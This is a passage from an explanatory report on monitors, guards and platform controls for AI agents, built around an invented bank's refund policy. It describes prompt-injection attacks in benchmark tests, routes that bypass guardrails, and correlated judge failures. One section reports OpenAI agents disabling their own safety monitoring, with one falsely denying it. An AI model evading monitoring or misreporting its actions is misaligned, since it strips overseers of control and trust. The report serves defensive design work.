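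One direction is simple, since a guard for a decidable policy can run the algorithm. For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists. Anyone could then use it to decide whether a text *w* is forbidden:

1. Run the language model with every combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until it produces *w*. The search must end, because the model can produce any text.
2. Give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it.
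3. Read off the verdict, which is correct because the guard is exact.

These steps are an algorithm for deciding the policy. An undecidable policy has no such algorithm, so it can't have an exact guard. Any guard for it must make infinitely many errors, because a programmer could in principle list and correct a finite number, which would make the guard exact. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

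Unlike a list of banned phrases, a policy that forbids any computer program that would ever issue a refund is undecidable. If a refund instruction is added to any program so that it runs only when the program finishes, the new program violates the policy exactly when the original one finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

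A monitor does not need to predict what a program will do, because it sees each action before it happens and can stop it. To enforce the ban on refunds, the monitor lets the program run until it attempts a refund, then stops it. It makes no errors, even though no guard could have judged the program in advance. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. Someone must specify the harmful actions, and the monitor must be able to see and stop every action.

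A policy engine at a gateway is a monitor of this kind for the calls that pass through it. A tool that sends an email also has typed arguments, but one of them is ordinary prose. If the violation is in the wording of the message, the monitor has to evaluate text, and the limits on guards apply to it too.

#### What the theorems leave open

The theorem about guards assumes that the policy is a given set of texts, but much of the difficulty with a rule such as "fair and balanced" is deciding which texts belong in the set. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the guards and judges in earlier tests missed so many violations. The bank's ban on false promises about refunds would be decidable if the meaning of each sentence were settled, because code could then check the account.

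Real assistants also have a maximum answer length, so they can produce only finitely many texts. A table listing the verdict for every text would therefore be an exact guard for any policy. Nobody could build that table in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>5,000</sup> sequences of 1,000 tokens.

A guard can make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate. Amer and colleagues show this with a finite list of texts that covers, say, 99.9% of what a model produces. A guard that passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else never misses a violation, and it blocks a permitted answer less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, but if the policy is undecidable, no general method can construct it.

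A low average error rate gives less protection against attackers, who look for the cases where the guard fails. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes a loss of at least $1,000. The expected loss is then at least five cents per use, however well the guard performs for ordinary customers. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of text specify a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and the kind of attacker. The advice is sound even where their theorem doesn't apply.

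### A proved decision procedure in tests

*LEANGUARD*, published in November 2026, describes a monitor for tool calls whose rules are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Like Cedar, the monitor denies a call unless a permit rule applies. It adds requirements, which every applicable call must meet, and conditions about the past, such as requiring the agent to have looked up an order before changing it.

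LeanGuard takes its facts from the firm's own database and from a record of earlier calls. It ignores claims in the conversation, such as a note that "the customer has approved this". If data is missing or malformed, it denies the call. Without that precaution, a rule that allows a refund when no earlier refund is on record could pass because the records failed to load.

The software can also require the customer's consent. It shows the customer the exact action and arguments to confirm, and each confirmation works only once. The invented bank could use this to enforce its rule that the account holder must ask.

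The developers proved that LeanGuard's decisions always match the formal definition of its policy language. The computer checks this proof when it builds the policy, so individual calls don't need separate proofs. The proof doesn't cover whether the rules match the English policy. For one benchmark, a language model drafted 45 rules covering 43 tools, and people reviewed and corrected them.

The developers tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on two benchmarks, τ²-bench and DTap. τ²-bench has customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. DTap includes attacks that instruct the agent directly or hide instructions in material it reads. When LeanGuard denied a call in these runs, it reported to the agent which rule had failed.

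| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeed | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: hidden attacks that succeed | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap telecom: ordinary tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| DTap telecom: direct attacks that succeed | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| DTap: attacks judged only on the reply's text | 41.0% | 30.2% |

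On τ²-bench, agents without a guard made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 conversations, and agents with LeanGuard made none. The LeanGuard result follows from the design, because the software doesn't carry out calls it has denied. The true number without a guard is probably much higher than 33, since the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented. LeanGuard stopped 338 attempts to make a change without the customer's confirmation.

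The small overall drop in completed tasks could be due to chance, but it was concentrated in the shop, where completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. One shop rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy and blocked 158 calls across the two sets of guarded runs.

The DTap results are less impressive than they look because the agents had permission to read records but not to change them. Attacks that needed a change could not succeed, and neither could many ordinary tasks. In medicine, for example, LeanGuard blocked agents from registering patients. In telecom, the restriction didn't reduce completion of ordinary tasks because they rarely required changes. The results don't show how many attacks would succeed against agents that have permission to do a full job.

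In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed a record. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement of company policy. The bank's false promise about the refund is the same kind of failure.

Agents recovered from more denials when LeanGuard explained them. After a bare refusal, they met the missing requirement and completed 34 of the denied actions, compared with 48 when LeanGuard named the failed rule and gave a hint. The developers also used Lean to search for small changes that would make a denied call acceptable. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, most often by sending a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so the agents never received these corrections. Such corrections ensure only that a call satisfies the rules. For example,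 cutting a $60 refund to $50 would satisfy the bank's limit even if the customer was owed nothing.

### A claim of absolute certainty

Rashie (2026) proposes a similar system for financial firms in *Type-Checked Compliance*, published in April, and makes much stronger claims for it. Rashie claims the system would give compliance "cryptographic-level" certainty and leave a firm "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

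In this design, compliance staff write a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, software combines the trade's details with current data, such as the firm's capital, and uses Lean to try to prove that the trade obeys the rule. The trade goes ahead only if the proof succeeds.

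The proof holds only for the formal rule and the data it was given. The English rule doesn't specify whether "available" capital excludes pending orders, or whether the limit applies to each trade or to the day's total. Aristotle could encode the wrong reading, and Lean would accept it as long as the code was valid. If the capital figure is an hour old, the proof applies to the capital available then, which may have changed since. Rashie acknowledges that the translation is the system's main vulnerability and that a mistaken or manipulated translation could authorise a violation.

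To reduce this risk, the paper proposes having the model match each English term to a fixed list of formal symbols before translating, and stripping untrusted text from its input. The list keeps terms consistent, but it can't ensure that the model uses the meaning of "available" the firm intended. The system would also run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach, in case the translation is compromised anyway. The sandbox could contain malicious code, but a bad trade would still reach the market if the gateway approved it.

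The paper reports no tests of the system. The paper's figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's testing of Cedar. The first phase of its deployment plan includes measuring how often the translation is wrong.

The legal argument is also weaker than it looks. Rashie argues that a filter that stops 99.9% of bad trades would fail the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on market access, because the firm must have "direct and exclusive control" of its safeguards. That phrase is about who controls the safeguards. Rashie also quotes the standard for how well they must work, which is that they be "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. Exact limits on trade size are a good way to meet that standard, but it doesn't require safeguards to stop every bad trade.

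### Permitted calls that are still wrong

A tool call can satisfy every rule and still be made for the wrong reason. If a customer writes "I thought the first one was free", the assistant might mistake the complaint for a refund request and refund the fee. An instruction hidden in a document could trigger the same call. The action, account and amount would be the same as in a proper refund, so no rule based on these fields could distinguish the wrong call from a proper one.

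A confirmation screen helps if the customer's own click creates the record of consent. In LeanGuard's tests, a language model simulated the screen by reading the conversation, and it sometimes got the consent wrong. One approval left out a limit the customer had set on the payment.

The model can also supply a false argument that is within the limits. If the fee was $35 and the assistant asks to refund $45, the bank's Cedar rule allows it. Reducing the number of arguments the model supplies generally leaves fewer for it to get wrong. Here, the bank can prevent the error by redesigning the tool to accept only the fee's reference number and look up the amount itself.

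### Harm from a sequence of calls

Sometimes each call is acceptable on its own but the combination does harm. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each just below the amount that needs approval. Cedar can't prevent this because it evaluates each request separately.

In August 2026 Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. A rule can require an approval within the past hour, count how often something has happened, or add up the amounts so far. It can also require an argument to match an earlier result. In one example from AWS, an agent can transfer money only to an account it looked up in the past hour.

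Such rules are easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 limit on total transfers. If the rule adds up completed transfers, three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 all pass, because none has finished when the engine checks the others. If it adds up requested transfers instead, the third fails. For actions allowed only once, LeanGuard avoids the problem by recording each call before it runs.

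Conditions about the past also make the rules harder to verify. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on these conditions, so a firm that adds them can no longer use it to check that set of rules for contradictions and widened access.

The bank also could not use Dogwood in AgentCore to enforce its twelve-month clause. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can cover at most the past 24 hours, and only within one session. The calling application supplies the session's identifier, and each new session starts with an empty history. A customer who opened a new chat would therefore have no refunds in the session history. The refund service still has to check the bank's permanent records to enforce a year-long limit.

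### Calls that bypass the gateway

AgentCore's rules apply only to tool calls that go through its gateway. If the assistant's server also holds a password for the accounts database, the model might change a balance without calling the refund tool. The engine would receive no request, so it could neither deny nor log the change.

A very general tool, such as one that can run any command on a computer, creates a similar gap even behind the gateway. A rule about refunds doesn't cover it, because its name doesn't show what a command will do. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls whose effects it couldn't determine, and nearly half were commands of this kind. Blocking these calls was safe but also stopped any legitimate work they would have done. The bank would do better to give its assistant a few narrow tools and have the refund service reject any call that doesn't come from the gateway.

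## Controls built into the platform

The bank's platform makes the refund service accept calls only from the gateway, so this rule applies to every assistant the bank runs. A check inside one application protects only that application, and the team that maintains it can forget the check or turn it off. A platform can also use information that an application may lack, such as who may read each document. But the makers of all four platforms compared here say in their documentation that some of their controls don't cover certain products or routes.

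### Whose permissions the assistant uses

A bank's assistant could log in to the accounts database under its own identity, with access to every customer's records, and rely on its code to request the right ones. If a misleading message confused the model, the assistant might then read another customer's records. The platform can reduce this risk by passing the customer's identity through to the database, which then returns only that customer's records, whatever query the model sends.

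Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, carries identity through in this way. According to its *AI governance guide*, the platform authenticates each call an agent makes to a model or tool. It then checks the call against the permissions in Unity Catalog, a central register of data, models and tools, and routes it through a gateway. Filters in the catalog can also limit which rows of a table a user sees. This suits assistants for staff, who already have accounts on the data platform. The bank's customers probably don't, so the bank would need something like a narrow lookup service that takes the account number from the login token.

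Document search should apply permissions before it adds text to the prompt. Once a confidential passage is in the prompt, the model can paraphrase it in ways that a filter on the answer may miss. Microsoft says that AI applications supported by Purview, its set of tools for protecting and tracking company data, never give the user or the model stored data that the user can't access.

An agent that runs under a user's identity has all of that user's permissions. A loan officer's AI assistant could change any file that the loan officer could, even if its task was only to summarise one. Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, instead gives each agent its own identity. People must explicitly share files with the agent, and permission for "all users" in the organisation doesn't let it read an encrypted file.

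Giving an agent its own identity creates a different risk when several people use it, because some of them may learn things from it that they don't have permission to see. Channel Agent, which answers questions in a shared Teams channel, has a similar problem. Microsoft says the agent checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel. The agent warns the person asking, and administrators can turn it off.

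### The refund request, layer by layer

If the bank had every control described in this section, the customer's request for a $35 refund would pass through these steps:

1. **Identity.** She logs in, and the login system issues a signed token with her account number.
2. **Approved list.** The gateway confirms that the bank has approved both this assistant and the model it calls.
3. **Retrieval.** The search covers the public fee schedule and her own account record. It leaves out other customers' records and a staff memo labelled "Internal".
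4. **Masking.** Software replaces her name and account number with placeholders. It keeps the date of her last refund, which the model needs.
5. **Required guardrail.** The platform applies the bank-wide filters to the prompt and later to the answer.
6. **Tool call.** The platform restores the account number, and the policy engine allows or denies the refund.
7. **Log.** The platform records the caller, the model, the text and the verdict of each check.

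Only the filter on the answer in step 5 could catch the false promise that her fee qualifies, and only if the filter has her account record. The other steps protect her data and the bank's money.

### What labels can miss

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or email. In Microsoft 365, a label can also encrypt the file and grant separate rights to view and copy its text. If an employee may view a file but not copy from it, Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, won't summarise the file for her but can give her a link to it. According to Microsoft, administrators have been able to write data-loss-prevention policies since November 2024 that stop Copilot from using files and emails with particular labels.

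These policies can't protect sensitive data that nobody has labelled, as IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* points out. Labelling a Teams site "Confidential" doesn't label the messages and files inside it, and Copilot doesn't recognise labels on meeting chats.

Labels can also be lost when an agent writes something new. Microsoft said in an announcement that its tools help ensure that agents "inherit and honor" labels, but according to its Agent 365 documentation, new content doesn't inherit labels from its sources. An agent could therefore turn a confidential file into an unlabelled summary, and a policy that relies on labels wouldn't stop another assistant from using that summary.

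### Why Salesforce turned off masking for agents

Masking hides personal data from an outside model. Salesforce, which sells sales and customer-service software, does this in its Trust Layer. The Trust Layer replaces a name such as "Jim" with a placeholder such as "Person_0" before sending the prompt to the model, then restores the name in the response. It finds sensitive data by looking for patterns and by using the customer's classification of its database fields.

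Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* gives two examples of masking that goes wrong. In one, a user asks for help downloading an Amazon app, but the software masks "Amazon" as a company name, so the model can't tell which app the user means. In the other, the software mistakes a ten-digit order number for a telephone number.

Errors like these are a greater problem for agents, which use the data to choose their next step. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that the company disabled masking in Agentforce, its product for agents, because masking added delay and interfered with planning and actions. Many customers had also reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent can't find accounts similar to a given one if masking hides the details it needs to compare.

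*What Are AI Guardrails?*, a Salesforce marketing page by De Leon, nevertheless lists masking among the controls built into Agentforce. The page may be describing the Trust Layer in general, or Salesforce may have changed the product since. Rather than rely on either account, a bank can give the agent an invented card number and check the Trust Layer's audit trail, which records masking.

Without masking, the main protection against misuse of data by the model's provider is a contract. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* describes agreements under which providers such as OpenAI don't retain customer data. These agreements limit what the provider may do with the data, but the provider still receives it. Salesforce has also announced support for models it hosts within its own network, starting with Anthropic's Claude.

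### Approved models and required guardrails

A list of approved models or agents is a control only if the platform refuses everything that isn't on it. Databricks' *AI governance with Unity Gateway* describes settings that restrict which Databricks-hosted models an organisation can use, either everywhere or by group. Microsoft's overview of agents shows those active in the last 30 days, which helps the bank find agents it didn't know about but doesn't stop them. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst's review of governance products, likewise notes that a product may list all of a company's AI systems but be able to control only some of them.

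In April 2026 Amazon began letting organisations require one guardrail across all their cloud accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). A central team creates the guardrail, saves a fixed, numbered version and attaches it to some or all accounts. The guardrail's filters then run on calls to models even if an application's developers did not request them.

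If the organisation, the account and the application each have a guardrail, all three apply, and the strictest setting takes precedence. This stops a team from weakening the central rules, but it also prevents justified exceptions. If the bank blocked all discussion of fraud techniques, its fraud investigators couldn't relax the filter for their assistant.

Several details determine whether the requirement really holds:

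- Developers can normally tag part of a prompt for checking, which leaves the rest unchecked. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) advises administrators to set the platform to ignore these tags. But the sample policy in the same guide is set to honour them, so a firm that copies it leaves the gap open.
- The central team must create the guardrail in each geographic region where it wants the filters to run.
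- Administrators can exempt named models, as AWS's *ModelEnforcement* shows.
- The required guardrail can't include Automated Reasoning checks, which suit the bank's refund rule particularly well. Each application has to add them itself.
- A mistake in the guardrail's identifier makes every Bedrock call in the affected accounts fail, so AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* recommends starting with a few accounts.

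Amazon also offers a service that leaves enforcement to the application. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that returns scores, which developers can use to have the application block, retry or only log. This gives developers more flexibility, but the bank again depends on each team to act on the scores.

Databricks' equivalent is the service policy, which runs before a model or tool receives a request, after it responds, or both. *Service policies for AI securables* explains that a policy can allow or deny the request or, for a tool call, ask the user to approve it. The policy can be ordinary code that reads the caller's identity and the tool's arguments, or a model judge. Any error in a policy blocks the request. This is safer for a refund, but a faulty policy could take the whole assistant out of service.

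Two Databricks design choices could surprise a bank. When a policy blocks a chat message, Databricks returns a normal response containing an explanation, so software that counts only error codes will miss the block. Once a user has approved a tool call, identical calls need no further approval for an hour. If the bank relied on this approval to control refunds, a second identical refund could go through without new approval. LeanGuard avoids this by using single-use confirmations.

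### Enforced, recorded or switched on

The table summarises the makers' descriptions of their own products.

| Platform | Can enforce | Only records or reports | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Required guardrails on calls through its main endpoint | Prompts, answers and the caller's identity | Neither guardrails nor the logging of prompts and answers |
| Microsoft Purview with Agent 365 | File permissions, encryption, and data-loss-prevention policies that include the agent | Audit events, sensitive data found in prompts, signs of risky or unethical behaviour | Auditing and detection of sensitive data |
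| Databricks Unity Catalog and Unity Gateway | Permissions, rate limits, spending caps and service policies | Usage, and the verdicts of policies set to "Log" | Permission checks; an administrator must attach each service policy |
| Salesforce Trust Layer | Limits on what agents can read and do; masking outside agents | Toxicity scores and the audit trail | Masking of some data types outside agents; toxicity detection on responses |

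Administrators have to add each agent in Microsoft's table entry to a data-loss-prevention policy, as they would a person. The agent isn't notified when a policy blocks its message, so it might carry on as if a customer had received a blocked email about a refund. Microsoft therefore tells the agent's owner to monitor the blocks.

Databricks' service policies were still in beta in late 2026. The company's *Create and attach a service policy* recommends first running a model judge in Log mode, which records what the judge would have blocked without blocking it.

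Salesforce's toxicity detection is always on for responses. In 2025, detection on prompts was still in beta, and customers had to turn it on themselves, according to destinationCRM's *Secure Your Agentic AI Implementations Now*.

Amazon's log entries automatically include the identity that made the call, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. If the bank's assistant makes every call under one shared identity, the log will contain the assistant's identity and not the customer's. The bank would have to add a customer reference itself, for instance in the optional field for custom tags.

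#### How well the filters work

There is little independent evidence on these platforms. Frontier compared 23 products in November 2026, but it relied on public documents and didn't test them. Amazon advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, but that figure is hard to interpret without a false-block rate or a description of the test. In the POLY-GUARD study, Amazon's filter missed about half of the finance violations and Microsoft's missed almost all of them. Those results cover text filters, and there appear to be no comparable public tests of how reliably the platforms apply permissions, labels or masking.

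Customers can usually adjust a vendor's filter but can't examine the model behind it. Databricks is more open than most. It shows customers the prompts for its built-in model judges, lets them choose the judging model, and can record each verdict with the judge's confidence. Databricks' *Governance for model serving endpoints (legacy)* also identifies the safety filter in its older gateway as Llama Guard 2, so a bank can look up that model's published results. Llama Guard 2 wrongly blocked many finance texts in POLY-GUARD, which is a good reason to test the filter before using it.

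### Traffic that misses the checks

Applications reach models on Amazon Bedrock through an endpoint, an internet address that accepts requests. Bedrock has two endpoints, and guardrails work only on the main one, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. The second endpoint has built-in web search and other features that the main one lacks, and some models are available only there. Both accept several of the same request formats and charge the same price per token, so a developer at a bank could easily switch to get web search and not realise that the bank's required guardrail no longer applies.

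The second endpoint also bypasses the log of prompts and answers. In AWS re:Post's *Bedrock Mantle endpoint activity missing from CloudWatch model invocation logs*, a customer asks why a test call is missing, and the accepted answer is that this is expected behavior. A separate Amazon service should still record that the call was made. The bank can prevent such calls by withholding the permission that the second endpoint requires, but it would lose the features available only there.

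Databricks has similar exceptions. Administrators can let its gateway forward requests to an outside provider unchanged, and service policies don't apply to those requests or to what Databricks calls Agent Services. The older gateway's guardrails checked an assistant's final answer but not the function calls it made along the way. At the bank, they would have checked the text about the refund but not the request to pay it.

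Coverage can differ between products from the same vendor. A data-loss-prevention policy that stops Copilot from summarising a labelled file can't stop Channel Agent from doing so. Copilot Cowork carries out long tasks across several applications, and Microsoft lists its controls separately because they may work differently from those in the rest of Copilot.

The same model may also have different safeguards depending on how people access it. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), NPR reported that when a nonprofit tested seven chatbots, about a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit reported comparable results on the web version, so missing safeguards may not explain the errors. A bank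 that builds on a developer interface should still find out which of the consumer product's safeguards it has to replace.

### Old permissions and a broken label check

Permission-aware retrieval applies existing permissions, including any mistakes in them. Suppose that years ago someone at the bank gave all staff access to a folder of salary reviews. Few people would have come across it, but an assistant that searches everything a user may open can find it in seconds. In a Gartner survey of IT leaders that IDM cites, 40% of organisations delayed introducing Copilot by at least three months because of this kind of oversharing. Microsoft offers tools that find widely shared files, label them in bulk or ask their owners to review who has access.

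A fault in the platform can also cause correct labels and policies to fail. In January 2026 Microsoft identified a bug that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential even where a policy prohibited it (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). The bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Those folders hold a user's own mail, so the bug probably exposed the messages to Copilot without showing them to other employees.

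Microsoft was rolling out a fix for the Copilot Chat bug by 10 February. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) describes a test run after the fix had arrived, using a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot reported that it had found the email but couldn't disclose its contents. Checking the settings would not have revealed the bug, because they were correct. A bank could have caught it by running the same test regularly.

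### Who may change a control

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. At the bank, an instruction such as "fix whatever is slowing this down" could have the same effect if a filter caused the delay and the agent had the right to change it. Withholding that right protects the filters better than telling the agent to leave them alone.

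Amazon prevents accounts that are subject to a required guardrail from editing it, and normally blocks the deletion of a guardrail that is in use. On Databricks, however, anyone with the "manage" permission on a service can attach a policy to it, and a workspace administrator can turn off the whole service-policy feature. An agent working on an administrator's behalf might be able to do the same. Administrators should therefore make these changes from a separate account that no agent can use.

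The bank also needs a record of who changed a control. Microsoft's Copilot guidance lists auditing of administrators' changes as not yet supported, so the bank might have to keep its own record.

Changes to these controls may also take time to reach users. Databricks reports that they typically take a minute or two, while Microsoft's *Exercise 2*, a training guide, allows up to 24 hours for some policies. A bank that finds its assistant revealing account data needs a faster way to stop it, such as revoking the assistant's access to the database.

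### One vendor or several

Using a single vendor's controls is simpler, because staff write each rule once and check the logs in one place. But it exposes the bank to that vendor's faults and decisions. The Copilot bug bypassed policies that customers had set up correctly, and when Salesforce turned off masking for agents, its customers had to rely on other protections.

A bank that uses several vendors has to express the same policy several times, and information may get lost between systems. Copilot Chat, for example, doesn't recognise labels or encryption on data it retrieves from outside sources through plugins and connectors. A document that one system treats as confidential may therefore look unrestricted in another.

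Databricks can send text to another company's guardrail and enforce the result, and it provides instructions for doing this with Amazon's guardrails. The bank could then apply the same filter on both platforms. But by default, Databricks blocks the request if the outside filter fails or responds too slowly, so an outage at one vendor can stop an assistant that runs on another.

The bank can enforce rules about its own transactions without relying on any of these vendors. If the twelve-month limit is built into the refund service, it applies no matter which company's assistant calls the service.

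## Combining the checks

Different kinds of checks tend to miss different violations, so a firm that runs several lets fewer through than it would with any one of them. But the combined miss rate is usually higher than the product of the individual miss rates, because checks often fail on the same answers. Each added check also blocks more good answers.

| Check | Examines | Compares it with | Typical delay | Characteristic miss |
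|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase or pattern rule | Wording | A fixed list | Under 1 ms | Paraphrase |
| Schema | A structured record | Permitted fields and values | Under 1 ms | A valid record with false content |
| Trained classifier | A message or answer | What it learned from labelled examples | 0.05 to 0.5 s | Violations unlike those examples |
| Model judge | An answer or action | The written policy | 0.5 to 10 s | Exceptions, and misreadings it shares with the assistant |
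| Grounding check | Each claim in an answer | Source documents | Grows with the number of claims | Omissions, and errors in the source |
| Logical proof | An answer translated into logic | Formal rules | 5 to 15 s | Mistranslation |
| Policy engine | A tool call | Permissions and limits | About 1 ms | A permitted call made for the wrong reason |
| Platform permissions | A request for data | The user's access rights | Part of the lookup | Rights that are too broad |
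| Human review | Whatever the reviewer opens | Policy, records and experience | Minutes | Errors in output that looks right |

The delays are approximate and depend on the hardware and the length of the text.

### Cheap checks first

Firms usually run deterministic checks first, then semantic checks, and keep proof or human review for the few high-stakes decisions. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) reports timings for the parts of such a system for AI agents. Verifying a message's signature and format took less than 0.02 milliseconds, and writing a log entry took 4 to 17 milliseconds. A model judge took about a second, which was nearly all of the total delay. If a fixed rule already forbids a refund, a bank has no reason to wait for the judge.

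If every check runs and any of them can block an answer, their order doesn't affect which answers get through. It affects only cost and delay, and early blocking saves little of either when violations are rare. For example, if a filter blocks 0.4% of answers, the judge must still check the other 99.6%.

A firm saves much more if the cheap check can also clear answers without running the expensive one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this arrangement for a tool that runs commands on a programmer's computer. Fixed rules allow harmless actions such as reading a file. Other actions go to a fast yes-or-no filter that is tuned towards blocking, and a slower model reasons about the ones it flags. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, the filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, so the slower model seldom runs.

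A fast judge can also decide the cases it is confident about and pass doubtful ones to a stronger judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by combining GPT-6 with Jev, a small model that scores options without writing text. The judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair, and together they matched GPT-6's accuracy on two new sets of pairs. A verdict took 0.16 seconds when Jev's choice stood and 2.2 seconds when GPT-6 had to decide. But Jev passed on so many cases to GPT-6 that the median time fell only from 1.91 to 1.87 seconds. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a weak first judge passed 92% to 100% of cases on, which left almost nothing to save.

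The miss rate can also rise while accuracy stays about the same. When *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) applied the method to grounding checks, the cost per thousand claims fell from $8.93 to $2.92 and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the pair accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for the stronger judge alone. Although that difference fell just short of statistical significance, a bank should still choose its confidence threshold by the miss rate rather than by accuracy.

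A check should clear an answer only if it tests for the errors that answer could contain. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the example of a format check on data that a model has read from an invoice. The check can reject the data but can't confirm that the account number is correct, so a record that passes should still go through further checks.

### The arithmetic of two checks

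Suppose the bank's assistants give 100,000 answers a day, of which 500 are violations. A fast filter misses 40% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.1% of good answers. A model judge misses 20% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of good answers. Either check alone can block an answer.

If the filter and the judge make independent errors, both miss 40% × 20%, or 8%, of the violations, so 40 pass. Using both checks also blocks more good answers than using either alone. The filter stops about 100 of the 99,500 good answers, and the judge stops 1% of the rest, about 994, for a total of about 1,094.

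Now suppose the judge catches every violation the filter catches. The 100 violations the judge misses then pass, just as they would without the filter, and the filter's false blocks remain.

| Arrangement | Violations that pass | Good answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 200 | 100 |
| Judge alone | 100 | 995 |
| Either can block, independent errors | 40 | 1,094 |
| Either can block, judge catches all that the filter does | 100 | 1,094 |
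| Both must agree to block, independent errors | 260 | 1 |

Real pairs of checks usually fall between the two "either can block" rows. With *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the miss rates and *r* for the correlation between the misses, the share of violations that both checks miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

When *r* is 0, this gives the 8% above. In this example *r* can't exceed about 0.61, which gives 20%.

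The last row of the table shows the opposite trade-off. The false-block rates of the two checks are multiplied together, so false blocks become rarer, but the misses add up. Anthropic's system works this way, blocking an action only if both the filter and the slower model object. Adding the slower model cut the false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A programmer who would otherwise face constant interruptions may accept the higher miss rate. For payments, the bank would do better to let either check block.

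### Why checks fail together

Checks that use models from different developers can still fail together, because the models learn from much of the same text and can share misconceptions. Checks also fail together when they receive the same incomplete record. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, identify language as another cause: if an input classifier can't parse Telugu written in Latin letters, the output classifier probably can't either.

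Ge's results show how large the effect can be. Ge tested judges on 457 synthetic malicious tool calls, in Chinese and in English translation, and combined them in pairs that blocked a call only if both judges objected. If either judge could block a call, a pair would miss only the calls that both judges missed. That rate can be calculated from the published figures by adding the two judges' miss rates and subtracting the miss rate of the pair Ge tested.

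| Pair of judges | Language | Miss rate of each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-4o-mini | Chinese | 3.5%, 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-4o-mini | English | 5.0%, 4.6% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B | Chinese | 3.5%, 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B | English | 5.0%, 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Both judges missed the same call roughly 10 to 16 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. A second judge still helped, but a bank that multiplied the miss rates would have greatly overestimated how much. Each figure in the last column is based on only about 4 to 11 calls, too few to tell whether two Qwen models share more misses than models from different companies.

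Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence entails another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated judges are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For nine judges this comes to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with less than 0.1% expected if their errors were independent, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of those shared errors may be debatable. If the misses of the bank's filter and judge were equally correlated, 78 violations would pass each day instead of 40.

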